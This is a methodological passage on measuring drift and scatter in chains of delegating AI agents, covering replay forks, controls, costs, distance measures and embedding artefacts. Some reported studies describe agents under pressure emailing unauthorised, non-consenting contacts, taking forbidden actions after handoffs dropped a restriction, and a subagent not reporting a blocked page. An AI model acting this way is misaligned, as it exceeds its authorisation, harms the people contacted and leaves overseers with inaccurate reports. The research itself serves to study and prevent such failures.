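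Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses forks to find the step that caused a failure. The method keeps all steps before step k, draws step k again from the same model, lets the run continue many times and compares the failure rates. An early, harmless step can seem important in this test, because redrawing it also redraws the decisive step that comes later. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new draw still clearly changes the outcome. (Differences between successive fork depths avoid this problem, because the later randomness is in both terms.)

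Forking at a single step can also mislead when a failure occurs only if two steps combine, because each step then seems fully responsible. For such cases Shah averages each step's contribution over different combinations of steps. In an artificial example with two equally responsible steps and one harmless one, this gave shares of responsibility of 0.44, 0.45 and roughly zero. The tests used artificial cases with known causes and mock tools, so they show that the method can work but not how well it works on long delegation chains.

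A single alternative run per step is weak evidence of that step's effect. In an example from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a coding agent fixed a bug after opening the test file, but failed in the one alternative run, where it opened the documentation instead. The training method attributes the whole difference to opening the test file, but the paper warns that one such pair does not establish the cause. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses 100 continuations with each sentence of a model's reasoning and 100 without it. It studies reasoning within one model, so only its method carries over to handoffs.

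Another option is to edit a stored brief. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does something similar with search agents. It deletes one document from the results at one step and replays the rest of the run, so everything before the deletion is identical. An experimenter could delete the ban on newspaper commentary from a brief at depth 4 and compare the continuations with and without it. However, *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models may restate a deleted sentence later in their reasoning. If a later agent brings the ban back, the comparison understates the ban's importance.

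### Relays, access to the original, and hierarchies

In the protocol above, each agent sees only the previous agent's brief, so the chain is a pure relay. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* attributes most of the loss in its chains to writing each note from the last one. Such loss is not inevitable, since the paper cites a 2021 experiment in which chains of people playing a video game did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives.

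A second set of chains should use the same tasks but also show every agent the user's original instruction. If agents partly return to the original at each step, V should level off and B² should stay small. If they all misread the original in the same way, B² will be above zero after the first handoff but won't necessarily grow. The difference between the two sets at each depth shows what agents lose when they no longer see the original. Experimenters should also check whether agents in the second set still use the brief, because an agent that just copies the original has reset the chain to depth 0.

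Many real systems divide a task among agents instead of passing on the whole task. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes how subagents in tools such as Claude Code may work on different parts at the same time and return their results to the main agent. A subagent assigned only to find the Asian suppliers should receive a brief that is far from the user's request, so this distance is not a sign of error. The briefs are also hard to compare across runs, because one run may split the task by region and another by type of chip. The experimenter can either prescribe the split or compare only the merged results.

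Information can also get lost on the way back up. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent could not open a World Bank page because the site didn't allow bots. It didn't report this, so the main agent kept sending it requests that failed for the same reason. In another case, the main agent rejected a subagent's date for a novel because it gave more weight to its own memory. A hierarchy two levels deep therefore has at least four points where content can change, and its results don't belong on the same curve as those of a relay at k = 2.

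### Controls

A copy-only chain shows how much the text changes when nobody asks for changes. Each agent is told to pass the text on word for word, and everything else stays the same. The change may not be zero. *The Drift Kernel*, by Seetha Ram and Elavazhagan, reports that four image generators all altered the picture when told to do nothing, and that the wording of the instruction made little difference. The paper measures change as the average squared distance from the original, which combines B² and V. Text models may well copy better than image models, but they could still drop lines or change formatting in long briefs.

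The experiment needs a separate control for length, because briefs often shrink along a chain, as the texts did in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment. A short text omits details however it was produced. To control for this, a single call rewrites the original instruction to the length of the brief at depth k. If executors do as badly with this rewrite as with the brief, the loss at depth k is probably due to compression and not to the number of handoffs.

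Varying the temperature helps separate out the change caused by random sampling. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had a small Llama model translate 30 news articles into French and back many times at five temperatures. At a temperature near zero, factual accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. It fell fastest at 1.0. The study followed one chain per article, so the faster fall could reflect more scatter, a stronger shift or both. With replicate chains, V should shrink as the temperature falls, and the experimenter can check whether B² also changes.

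A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical runs. Shah notes that hosted models still vary because of rounding and the way servers group requests, and that some recent models may not accept a temperature setting. A local model with a fixed seed, serving one request at a time, did produce identical runs. Even when runs are identical, the single path at temperature zero may not pass through the middle of the chains at normal temperature, so its distance from the start can't replace their B².

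Controls should run to the full depth of the chain, because a short run could miss an effect that grows over many steps. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, a study of repeated editing, the benefit of removing irrelevant documents grew as the edits went on and reached 2–8% by the end. An effect could grow in a similar way in a delegation chain.

The order of the runs matters because conditions may change during the experiment. Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, tested for this in a study of 31,200 generated texts. The study scored, from 0 to 1, how unevenly a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words or word parts. The score changed by about 0.000015 with each text in the run order (p < 10⁻¹⁴). At that rate, it would change by 0.015 over a thousand texts, which is more than the 0.008 difference among the study's three large transformer models on ordinary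 prompts.

Hryszko suspects that the state of the hardware or changes in numerical precision caused the trend. The test adjusted for temperature but not for prompt type, so if similar prompts ran together, their order may explain part of the trend. Hryszko recommends shuffling the order of both temperatures and prompt types. The score measures probabilities rather than finished texts, and nobody has shown that an order effect of this size changes a brief.

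In a chain experiment, depth is correlated with time because depth 12 always comes after depth 1. The worst schedule runs the first handoff of all chains, then the second, and so on, because any change in the service then looks like an effect of depth. It is better to run each chain from start to finish, with the chains of all tasks and conditions in random order, so that each depth occurs throughout the experiment. Executions and gradings can run in completely random order because the briefs are already stored.

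### What an instruction to be accurate changed

The wording of the handoff instruction can change the result as much as a control does. To test this, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that use language models to simulate human groups, repeated an earlier telephone game with three different instructions: to pass the message on "as accurately as possible", to pass it on with no mention of accuracy, and to be as inaccurate as possible. For each instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 20 texts through 15 transmissions, with five runs per text, which made 100 chains.

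Similarity to the original text fell significantly faster without the instruction to be accurate (coefficient 0.011, p < 0.0001). The difference between not mentioning accuracy and asking for deliberate inaccuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), but its estimated coefficient was larger (0.044) and much less precise, so this comparison doesn't show that the two wordings had the same effect.

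The error bars were narrowest for the neutral wording. This might mean that chains without steering move together, with more drift and less diffusion, but similarity scores don't measure direction, and the error bars also include differences between the 20 texts. The statistical model has a term for each chain but none for each text, although five chains share each text. Comparing the stored messages from the five runs of each text could show whether the chains do move together.

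*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the accuracy instruction as a flaw because it hides how agents would behave without it. In a delegation experiment, the instruction is part of the system under test, so its wording should match the real system's. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked each agent to share "the important parts" of the text, which invites it to leave something out. The losses they found therefore don't show what would happen if agents were told to preserve every requirement.

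In the same audit, six recent models were shown the instructions from published simulations and correctly guessed the purpose of the experiment in 65.2% of cases. An agent that recognises a telephone game may take unusual care, so the task briefs should look like ordinary work.

### What the experiment costs

With 20 tasks, 30 chains per task and 12 depths, the experiment needs 20 × 30 × 12 = 7,200 handoffs before any execution. Published experiments have divided their calls differently:

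| Experiment | Starting texts | Chains per text | Depth | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghafouri and Ferrara, news article | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Perez and colleagues, one model and one task | 20 | 5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| *The PIMMUR Principles*, one wording | 20 | 5 | 15 | 1,500 |
| Mohamed and colleagues, one model, language and set of texts | 150 | 1 | 100 round trips | 30,000 |
| Example | 20 | 30 | 12 | 7,200 |

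Executions are likely to take far more model calls than handoffs, since a handoff can be a single call while an executor may need dozens. Executing every brief twice would require 14,400 executions. Executing only the briefs at depths 1, 2, 3, 6, 11 and 12 halves this to 7,200 and still includes neighbouring odd and even depths, which would reveal an alternating chain. Executing the original instruction 30 times per task adds 600 executions as a baseline. Grading all 7,800 results with a language model under three wordings would add 23,400 calls, which can be avoided by using tasks with automatic tests.

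The chains that also receive the original instruction need the full 7,200 handoffs, but the other comparison conditions can be smaller. Copy-only chains with five replicates per task take 1,200 handoffs, and a low-temperature condition on five of the tasks takes 1,800. One length-matched rewrite for each brief at depth 12 adds 600 calls. With the main experiment, the total is 18,000 calls before execution and grading.

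If the budget is too small for the full experiment, postponing executions is safer than cutting chains. An executor can work on a stored brief months later, as long as the same model version is still available. Chains added later may run under different conditions from the first ones, so the experimenter has to check whether the two batches differ.

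## What should displacement be measured in, and from what reference point?

To calculate B² and V, the experimenter must turn each stored brief or graded result into a number or a list of numbers, and choose a point from which to measure displacement. Either choice can change the crossover depth k* even if the chains stay the same. In an example below, recording only whether each chain succeeds gives a crossover depth of 23, while checking each requirement separately gives 231 for the same chains.

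| Measurement | Mean | Spread | Exact split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Average vector, usually shorter than length one | Average squared distance from that vector | Yes |
| Scored property, such as text length | Average score | Variance of the scores | Yes |
| Answer probabilities | Average of the probabilities or of their logarithms | Squared distance or Kullback–Leibler divergence | Yes, if the average suits the distance |
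| Unit-test vector | Pass rate of each test | Variance of each test's result, averaged over tests | Yes |
| Pass/fail | Success rate p | p(1 − p) | Yes, but all failures count as the same |

### Distances that split exactly

Few measures of error split as neatly as squared distance. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, considers continuous measures that are never negative and are zero only when two points coincide. The paper proves that the only ones with an exact split are g-Bregman divergences. An ordinary Bregman divergence starts from a strictly convex function A, such as a parabola, and takes the height of A at one point t above the tangent at another point y:

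D(t, y) = A(t) − A(y) − (t − y)·∇A(y).

When A(x) = ‖x‖², this height is the squared distance. The "g" allows an invertible change of scale before the distance is measured. Up to such a change, squared distance is the only symmetric measure that splits exactly. Absolute differences don't split exactly, and neither does a count of right and wrong answers if the "mean" must itself be right or wrong.

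Changing the scale of measurement can create or remove drift. Suppose two chains start from a 100-word brief and end with 50 and 200 words. Their mean final length is 125 words, so the drift is 25 words. On a logarithmic scale, the halving and doubling cancel, so the drift is zero. Both scales separate drift from diffusion exactly, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand whether gaining 100 words matters as much as losing 50.

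Any score of the text itself works this way, but the judge's score in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* does not, because it measures distance from the original report.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Embedding studies usually report the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors **a** and **b** of length one,

‖**a** − **b**‖² = ‖**a**‖² + ‖**b**‖² − 2**a**·**b** = 2(1 − cos(**a**, **b**)).

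One minus the cosine is therefore half a squared distance, and it splits exactly if the mean is the ordinary average of the vectors. This average has a length R below 1 unless all chains agree, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. If c is the cosine between the average and the starting vector, then

V = 1 − R² and B² = 1 + R² − 2Rc.

With R = 0.8 and c = 0.95, V is 0.36 and B² is 0.12, which add up to 0.48.

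Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, rescales the average to length one and uses it as the centre of a set of texts. The split is then no longer exact. In the example, the two parts become 0.40 and 0.10, which sum to 0.50 instead of 0.48. Heskes's proof requires the mean to belong to the set of allowed points, but the average of unit vectors lies inside the sphere. Allowing points inside the sphere too restores the exact split.

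The ordinary average also has a drawback. If chains scatter evenly around the start, c is 1 but B² is (1 − R)², which is above zero even though no direction dominates. The ratio B²/V is then (1 − R)/(1 + R), which is always below 1, so this effect can't cause a crossover alone, but it can make one happen earlier. Reporting c next to B² lets readers spot the problem.

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) tracks posts by AI agents on the social platform Moltbook. It measures drift as one minus the cosine between the mean embeddings of successive samples, which does not depend on R. It also reports φ, the average cosine between pairs of texts within a sample. For N unit vectors, φ can be converted into spread using V = (1 − φ)(N − 1)/N.

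### Answer probabilities

When each run ends with a probability for every possible answer, the experimenter can treat the probabilities as coordinates and use squared distance (the Brier score). Hägele and colleagues mainly use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where KL(p‖q) is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the answers. If f stands for one run's probabilities and y puts all the probability on the correct answer, then

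average of −ln f(correct) = KL(y‖f̄) + average of KL(f̄‖f).

The two terms on the right are the bias and the variance. (The paper's printed equation lacks the minus sign.) The central prediction f̄ is a normalised geometric mean, computed by averaging the logarithm of each answer's probability over the runs, exponentiating, and rescaling the results to sum to one. If Z is their sum before rescaling, the variance is −ln Z. The bias contains +ln Z, so the ln Z terms cancel when the bias and variance are added.

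The same runs can fall on opposite sides of a crossover under the KL and Brier splits. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and two runs give the correct one probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30.

| Split | Central probability of the correct answer | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.867 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Brier | 0.645 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The KL split attributes 76% of the error to variance, but with the Brier score the bias is slightly larger.

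KL divergence also complicates averaging. An ordinary average of the two runs' probabilities gives the correct answer 0.645 and raises the KL bias from 0.14 to 0.44. Only averaging the logarithms would leave the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues averaged probabilities, found that the KL bias fell slightly as they combined more runs, and used the Brier score for that result in their main text. They attribute the change to smoothing, which adds 10⁻¹² to every probability to avoid the logarithm of zero, but ordinary averaging could change the bias even without it.

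For plain right-or-wrong answers, error can also be split into bias and variance. The bias is 1 if the most common answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and the variance is the share of runs that give another answer. When the most common answer is wrong, deviations from it can help, so the variance has to be subtracted from the bias. Because variance is added for some questions and subtracted for others, the average bias and average variance over many questions no longer add up to the average error.

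### Unit tests and the pass/fail trap

For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues record which unit tests each run's code passes, as a list of ones and zeros. They measure error from a list of all ones. If ȳⱼ is the share of runs that pass test j, then

B² = average over tests of (1 − ȳⱼ)²,

V = average over tests of ȳⱼ(1 − ȳⱼ),

and their sum is the average share of failed tests.

Suppose a task has four tests and every run fails exactly one. If every run fails the same test, B² is 0.25 and V is zero. If each run fails a randomly chosen test, every pass rate is 0.75, so B² is 0.0625 and V is 0.1875. Recording only whether a run passes all four tests would hide this difference, because every run fails in both cases.

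Some of the shared error can come from the scoring rules. When a run reaches the limit of 250 messages or one hour, Hägele and colleagues score the task as if the code had not changed, so all such runs of a task get the same list of results, whatever went wrong in each.

A single pass or fail has a more serious problem. With a success rate p and squared error,

B² = (1 − p)² and V = p(1 − p),

so B²/V = (1 − p)/p. Bias exceeds variance exactly when success falls below one half, whatever caused the failures.

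Suppose that each handoff preserves the task with probability 0.97, the rate that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses as an illustration, and that failures are independent and permanent. The success rate is 0.512 at depth 22 and 0.496 at depth 23, so B² overtakes V at depth 23. This crossover is just the depth by which half the chains have failed. It would be 7 if the probability were 0.90 and 69 if it were 0.99. One chain may have lost the ban on commentary and another the number of suppliers, but both score zero, so they appear to have made the same error.

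A checklist shows whether the failures have anything in common. Suppose the brief contains ten requirements and each failed handoff drops one at random. At depth 23, each requirement survives in 93% of chains. Averaged over the requirements, B² is 0.0045 and V is 0.062, so the errors are still mostly random. B² overtakes V only at depth 231, when the typical chain has lost about half its requirements and the loss has become a shared tendency. If every failed handoff instead drops the same requirement, the checklist also puts the crossover at depth 23.

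The depth of the false crossover also depends on how error is split into bias and variance. If the experimenter treats each pass or failure as a probability of one or zero and uses the KL split with smoothing of 10⁻¹², bias exceeds variance only when the success rate falls below about one third. With 97% success per handoff, that happens at depth 37.

### Why rescaling similarity can move the crossover

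Raw cosines are hard to interpret because each encoder (the model that turns texts into vectors) has its own scale. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to 0–1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. Tacheny therefore fits an increasing function for each encoder that maps cosines to human ratings. One option is isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases.

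An increasing function never reverses the order of two pairs, although a flat step can produce ties. In an earlier study of loops, Tacheny uses isotonic calibration and argues that the study's conclusions would hold under any rescaling that preserves order. This argument is reasonable for the study's own measures, provided that the thresholds change with the scale. For instance, the study measures dispersion as the largest deviation of any text from the centre, and the most distant text stays the most distant after rescaling.

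The crossover, however, compares one displacement with an average over many chains, and rescaling can reverse the order of averages. In this invented example, an S-shaped calibration curve turns cosines of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.84 into 0.96, 0.70 and 0.30:

| Comparison | 1 − cosine | 1 − calibrated similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Start and centre of the chains | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Centre and the nearer half of the chains | 0.02 | 0.04 |
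| Centre and the farther half of the chains | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Average over all chains | 0.09 | 0.37 |

The shared displacement is larger than the average scatter on the raw scale but smaller on the calibrated scale, so the chains have passed the crossover only on the raw scale.

Calibration also gives a number for each pair of texts but no coordinates to average, so displacement generally can't be split exactly into drift and diffusion. Flat steps in the calibration curve are a smaller risk, because a chain that moves within one step appears not to move. Ties changed Tacheny's rank correlations by at most 0.0007, so this should matter only for very small movements.

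The calibrated scale depends on whose ratings it was fitted to. The average gap between calibrated scores and human ratings was 0.013–0.039 on new pairs from the same benchmark, but 0.064–0.140 on two datasets with different rating instructions. It is therefore safer to calculate B² and V from the raw vectors, despite the encoder's own distortions, and to use calibration only to describe the result in terms of human ratings.

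### Measuring along one axis

An embedding records every change of wording, including many that don't affect the goal. Suppose the constant push from the earlier model lies entirely along one axis, from a narrow task to a broad one. If m² = 0.0004 and the total noise is s² = 0.0064, then k* = 0.0064/0.0004 = 16. If only 0.0004 of that noise lies along the axis, measuring only along the axis gives k* = 0.0004/0.0004 = 1.

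Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. At depth 5, the briefs as a whole differ mostly at random, while their scope has already shifted mostly in one direction. Someone who cares about scope needs the second result. But measuring along a chosen axis would show no drift if the push were at right angles to it.

One way to define such an axis is to embed pairs of briefs that differ only in scope and average the differences. A less drastic option is to give some directions more weight than others, since weighted squared distances also split exactly into B² and V. The experimenter has to choose the axis or weights before seeing the results, because an axis drawn through the observed mean displacement keeps all of B² but only part of V, which makes any set of chains look more biased.

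### The reference point

Changing the reference point changes B² but not V. The briefs that asked for 12, 14, 14, 14 and 16 suppliers had a B² of 16 relative to the user's 10. If the main agent had aimed for 14 because it expected to discard 4, B² relative to that target would be 0, and V would still be 1.6.

Without a reference point, only the variance, V, is defined. Hägele and colleagues had no reference point for open-ended questions about an AI's attitude to matters such as its own survival, so they embedded 30 answers per question and reported only the variance.

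In delegation, measuring displacement from the user's instruction can mislead, because a subagent's brief should usually be narrower than its parent's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats narrowing as a safeguard, with each agent passing on no more authority than it received. If all replicate chains specialise in the same legitimate way, their distance from the original instruction counts as drift. A subagent that receives the whole request has zero displacement, even though its parent has not divided the work.

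The experimenter can avoid the problem by writing a reference brief for each subtask before the experiment. Another way is to list the actions and sources that the parent brief permits, and count only the additional ones that each new brief permits. Dropping the ban on newspaper commentary would count as widening, because it permits a new source. This measure would miss an unwanted restriction to Asian suppliers, so it has to be combined with a check for missing work.

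Comparing each brief with its parent shows where a change happened, but it can hide how much small changes add up. "Ten" became "ten or more" and then "thorough" in two modest steps. When Tacheny had a model reword one sentence 50 times, consecutive versions had a calibrated similarity of 0.82 to 0.95, while similarity to the original settled near 0.75. Kopteva's drift measure also compares each sample with the one before it.

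For finished work, the results at depth 0 are a better reference than a perfect score. A test that passes 60% of the time at both depth 0 and depth 10 has a B² of 0.16 relative to a perfect score, even though the handoffs did not change the pass rate. The experimenter should compare with the mean of the depth-0 results, because comparing with one random result adds a third term, the scatter of the reference results, which Heskes calls intrinsic noise.

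The right reference sometimes changes during the task. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned tasks with known answers into conversations in which the user revises the request. The mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations included more superseded and withdrawn information. An agent that keeps following the first request has no displacement from it but gives the wrong answer. In such tasks, the reference at each depth should be the set of requirements in force at that point.

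### When plans and actions disagree

Measuring what an agent prepares to do can give a different result from measuring what it does. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested this with a simulated Hong Kong asset manager and a database of 415 invented contacts. A single agent, with no delegation, had to email quarterly updates to clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 contacts qualified in the main comparison. A manager then pressured the agent by complaining up to six times that the number was too low, but never gave permission to contact anyone else.

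Voroshilov measured drift at two stages. Query drift occurred when the agent left one of the three conditions out of its search for contacts, and action drift occurred when it emailed people outside the authorised group.

| Purpose in the agent's instructions | Complaints | Runs with query drift | Runs with action drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 3 | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Stated | 6 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
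| Vague | 6 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

Stating the purpose made no difference when displacement was measured by queries, but when it was measured by actions, the number of runs with breaches fell from 13 to 4 under the same pressure. (The abstract's figure of two is for three complaints.) Measuring the text of the emails would not have shown the breaches, because each message was correct in itself and only the list of recipients was wrong.

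The agent's queries show whether runs drifted in the same direction, which a count of drifted runs cannot. In a version of the database where few clients had recorded consent, the agent dropped the consent condition in all fifteen runs. In the main version, it kept consent and dropped the investor condition. Voroshilov's explanation is that the agent gives up whichever condition is "cheapest in candidate volume". This fits the first case but not the second, where dropping consent would have enlarged the pool to 140 contacts and dropping the investor condition to only 94.

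Even without pressure, one to five recipients per run could not be shown to qualify, because duplicate records contradicted each other. Voroshilov subtracts this baseline before reporting drift. At first, the simulation also returned the fifty most compliant records for wider searches, so the agent could not reach ineligible people however far it widened its search. Voroshilov found this in an audit and discarded the affected runs. The study is still limited. It covers one invented firm and mostly one model, and breaches were scored only by an author who sells advice on AI governance.

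Handoffs show a similar gap. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, a reviewer correctly identified a missing approval, and a handoff passed the finding to an agent that had to act. After repeated compression, 97.2% of handoffs no longer presented the finding as a restriction, but the final agent took a forbidden action in only 31.9% of cases. Handoffs that left the problem for someone else to resolve later lost the restriction less often (76.7%) but led to forbidden actions more often (60.8%). All the compression stages were simulated in a single response, so these figures don't show how the loss grows over multiple real stages.

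### What each remedy changes

Asking each agent to restate the overall goal puts the user's words into every brief. This makes the text more similar to the original even if the agents ignore those words, so an experiment also has to test whether restating the goal improves the results.

Voroshilov's closest equivalent was to repeat the authorised purpose at every turn. In fifteen runs that combined this with a log and a check before each email, the agent still widened its search eleven times but never tried to email the wrong people. With the log and the check but no stated purpose, it widened its search in every run and tried between two and twelve times per run to send emails that the check blocked. In two of those runs, no email reached anyone. Adding a limit on the search tool to all the other controls also stopped the wider searches.

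If the user may change the request, repeating the original goal can preserve mistakes. Zhang and colleagues instead kept an explicit record of the requirements that still applied, which raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.467.

The wording of a restriction in a brief also matters. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, agents that received damaged handoffs took forbidden actions in 81.2% of cases. A reminder of the missing approval reduced this only to 73.4%, but a label with an instruction to stop reduced it to zero. In another test, an instruction to check authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6% but did not repair the damaged handoffs. In a longer chain, an agent without that instruction could receive the same damaged text and act on it.

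## Which apparent drift comes from the embedding model?

Some of the drift in an embedding analysis can come from the encoder rather than the agents. Unit-length vectors produce a small B² even if the chains only scatter. Crowded embeddings can make lost detail look like a preferred direction. The first model call also changes the style of human prose in every chain at once. Encoders can also miss real drift, because a one-word edit may reverse an instruction but barely move its vector.

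| Source of error | Effect on B² | Effect on V | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Raises it slightly | Lowers it slightly | Repeat the calculation in the tangent plane |
| Crowded embeddings | Depends on the direction of movement | Depends on the direction of scatter | Compare with unrelated texts |
| Restyling at the first call | Usually raises it from depth 1 | Little | Measure from neutral paraphrases |
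| Length, format and truncation | Raises it if all chains change alike | Raises it if they change differently | Match the length, strip the formatting, count tokens |
| Weak response to small words and numbers | Hides shared errors | Hides errors that differ between chains | Make edits with a known effect on meaning |

(A limited number of chains also raises B², for a statistical reason that has nothing to do with the encoder.)

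### Curvature

As noted earlier, vectors of length one lie on a sphere but their average lies inside it, so pure scatter gives a small B². If q is the length of the average (R in the earlier formulas), chains that scatter evenly around the start have

B² = (1 − q)² and V = 1 − q².

With q = 0.9, B² is 0.01 and V is 0.19. This B² looks like drift even though the chains have no preferred direction, but it is too small to cause a crossover by itself.

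The growth of this false drift is more misleading than its size. While V is small, 1 − q is about V/2, so B² is about V²/4. If V grows as ks², the false B² grows as k²s⁴/4, exactly as it would under a constant push of s²/2 per step. With the earlier value of s² = 0.0064, that push is 0.0032. Extrapolating the curves for V and B² would predict that they cross at depth 4/s² = 625, which can't happen because V never exceeds 1.

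Curvature can tip the balance when there is real drift too. If c is the cosine between the average and the start, then

B² = (1 − q)² + 2q(1 − c).

With q = 0.7 and c = 0.68, V is 0.51 and B² is 0.09 + 0.448 = 0.538. The 0.09 comes from curvature and the 0.448 from the change of direction. Drift appears to exceed diffusion, but it would not without the curvature term.

Measuring in the tangent plane, the flat plane that touches the sphere at the starting vector, removes that term. If θ is the angle between a chain's vector and the start, the chain's position in the plane is the part of its vector at right angles to the start, rescaled to length θ. These positions are ordinary flat coordinates with the start at zero, so they split exactly into B² and V. If all chains in the first example lie at the same angle from the start, θ is 0.451 radians, B² is zero and V is 0.203.

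The tangent plane distorts distances far from the start. At an angle of 60 degrees (a cosine of 0.5), it stretches sideways distances by about a fifth, so it is most useful for chains that have stayed fairly close to the start.

### Crowded embeddings

Many encoders place all texts in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. Researchers call this crowding anisotropy. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured it in 19 encoders. The table shows five of them, with the squared distance calculated as 2(1 − cosine):

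| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Squared distance between unrelated texts | Share of variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 1.97 | 0.3% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 1.38 | 0.2% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.61 | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.86 | 15.0% |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.008 | 41.1% |

A high cosine between unrelated texts means their vectors share a common component. This component has little effect on the ratio B²/V, because subtracting one vector from another removes it, but it does shrink all distances. A squared displacement of 0.1 is 5% of the squared distance between unrelated texts in all-mpnet-base and 16% in E5-large, so comparing displacements across encoders requires dividing each by its encoder's baseline.

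A dominant coordinate is a more serious problem for the ratio. In GPT-2, one coordinate out of 768 accounts for 41% of the variance. If all chains move along it, B² mostly measures whatever that coordinate represents. The same is true of V if the chains scatter along it. Earlier research cited by Parupudi linked such coordinates to how often words occur, so a shared move towards common words could look like a large change of meaning.

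An encoder can have a high baseline cosine without a dominant coordinate. E5-large is one example, and Parupudi found that cosine worked as well on it as any simple alternative. Removing the ten directions of greatest variance raised the average correlation with human labels from 0.324 to 0.417 on the nine encoders with dominant coordinates, but lowered it by 0.014 on the ten others, because there those directions carried real information. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise warns that spreading embeddings more evenly doesn't help every task. For a chain experiment, it is simpler to choose an encoder whose embeddings are already well spread than to correct one whose embeddings are crowded together.

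Parupudi's other remedy for crowded encoders, comparing the rank order of the coordinates, raised the correlation by 0.053. This is compatible with a split into B² and V if the experimenter converts each vector to standardised ranks and then uses squared distance. Summing absolute differences also helped, but that sum doesn't split exactly into B² and V.

Even a good encoder can make forgetting look like a choice of direction. Suppose that chains lose all trace of the original and end as random, unrelated texts. If g is the mean cosine between unrelated texts, the squared length of their average is about g, so V is 1 − g. For a start with cosine **x₀** to that average vector **μ**,

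B² = 1 + g − 2**x₀**·**μ**.

For a typical starting text, **x₀**·**μ** equals g, so B² is also 1 − g. Chains whose output no longer depends on the starting text therefore reach a ratio of 1, the value that marks a crossover, even though they have no bias toward any topic or reading.

An unusual starting text raises the ratio of B² to V. In E5-large, with g = 0.696, a start with **x₀**·**μ** = 0.60 would give a B² of 0.496 and a V of 0.304. The effect is much weaker in a well-spread encoder such as all-mpnet-base, where even a start with **x₀**·**μ** = 0 gives a B² of 1.016 and a V of 0.984.

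Partial forgetting has a similar effect, since a brief that loses its details becomes more like an average brief. One test is to start chains from several unrelated tasks and see whether they all move towards the same average vector. Another is to delete random sentences from the original briefs. If the shortened texts move in the same direction as the chains, the drift probably reflects lost detail, which still matters but doesn't show that the agents are biased towards a particular interpretation of the task.

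### Restyling at the first call

A user might type "need a report on the chip shortage, ten suppliers, no newspaper stuff". The first agent is likely to turn this into full sentences, perhaps with headings and a numbered list. This changes the text but may not change the task. Every chain makes roughly the same change, so it counts as drift.

A single shared shift distorts the curves at all later depths. For example, the constant push from before (m = 0.02, s = 0.08) has its crossover at depth 16. Adding a restyling shift with squared length 0.02, at right angles to the push, changes B² to 0.02 + 0.0004k². B² then exceeds V up to depth 4, falls below it from depth 5 to depth 11, and exceeds it again from depth 12. If the shift's squared length is above 0.0256, B² exceeds V at every depth, and the chains look biased throughout.

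The experimenter can remove the shift by replacing the original as the reference point with the average embedding of about 30 paraphrases. The same model writes each paraphrase directly from the original, with an instruction to keep every requirement. A single paraphrase is a poor reference because its random wording would count as displacement in every chain.

The new reference can also hide real drift. If the model tends to drop the ban on newspaper commentary even when it paraphrases, the loss becomes part of the reference and disappears from B². The paraphrases therefore need checking against the list of requirements, and the results should include B² measured from both reference points. The difference between the two values shows how much the first rewrite contributes.

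Restyling may also take more than one call. In Tacheny's rewriting loop, each instruction asked for a slightly more natural and fluent sentence. The versions up to step 18 formed one cluster, and those from step 21 to step 50 formed another. Measuring drift from the first paraphrase would not have removed that later move. The experiment followed one sentence once with one small model and did not isolate the first call, so it can't be used to estimate how large the first shift usually is. A second set of chains that starts from a model-written paraphrase would allow that estimate. If B² is lower at depth 1 in these chains than in the original ones but grows at the same rate afterwards, restyling explains the difference.

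### Length, format and truncation

Length can affect measured distance even when the number of steps is the same. Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, repeatedly hid one random word or word part of a text and let the language model BERT fill the gap. After 10,000 such steps, the cosine distance from the original grew with the logarithm of the text's length. The size of this effect doesn't carry over to briefs, because the texts had largely lost their meaning and the experiment didn't involve delegation. Still, short and long briefs can differ in displacement even if agents preserve them equally well.

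Briefs that shrink along a chain add a second problem, because the shared change in length could account for some of the chains' mean displacement. To check this, the experimenter embeds the length-matched rewrites from the experimental design and measures how much of that displacement they reproduce.

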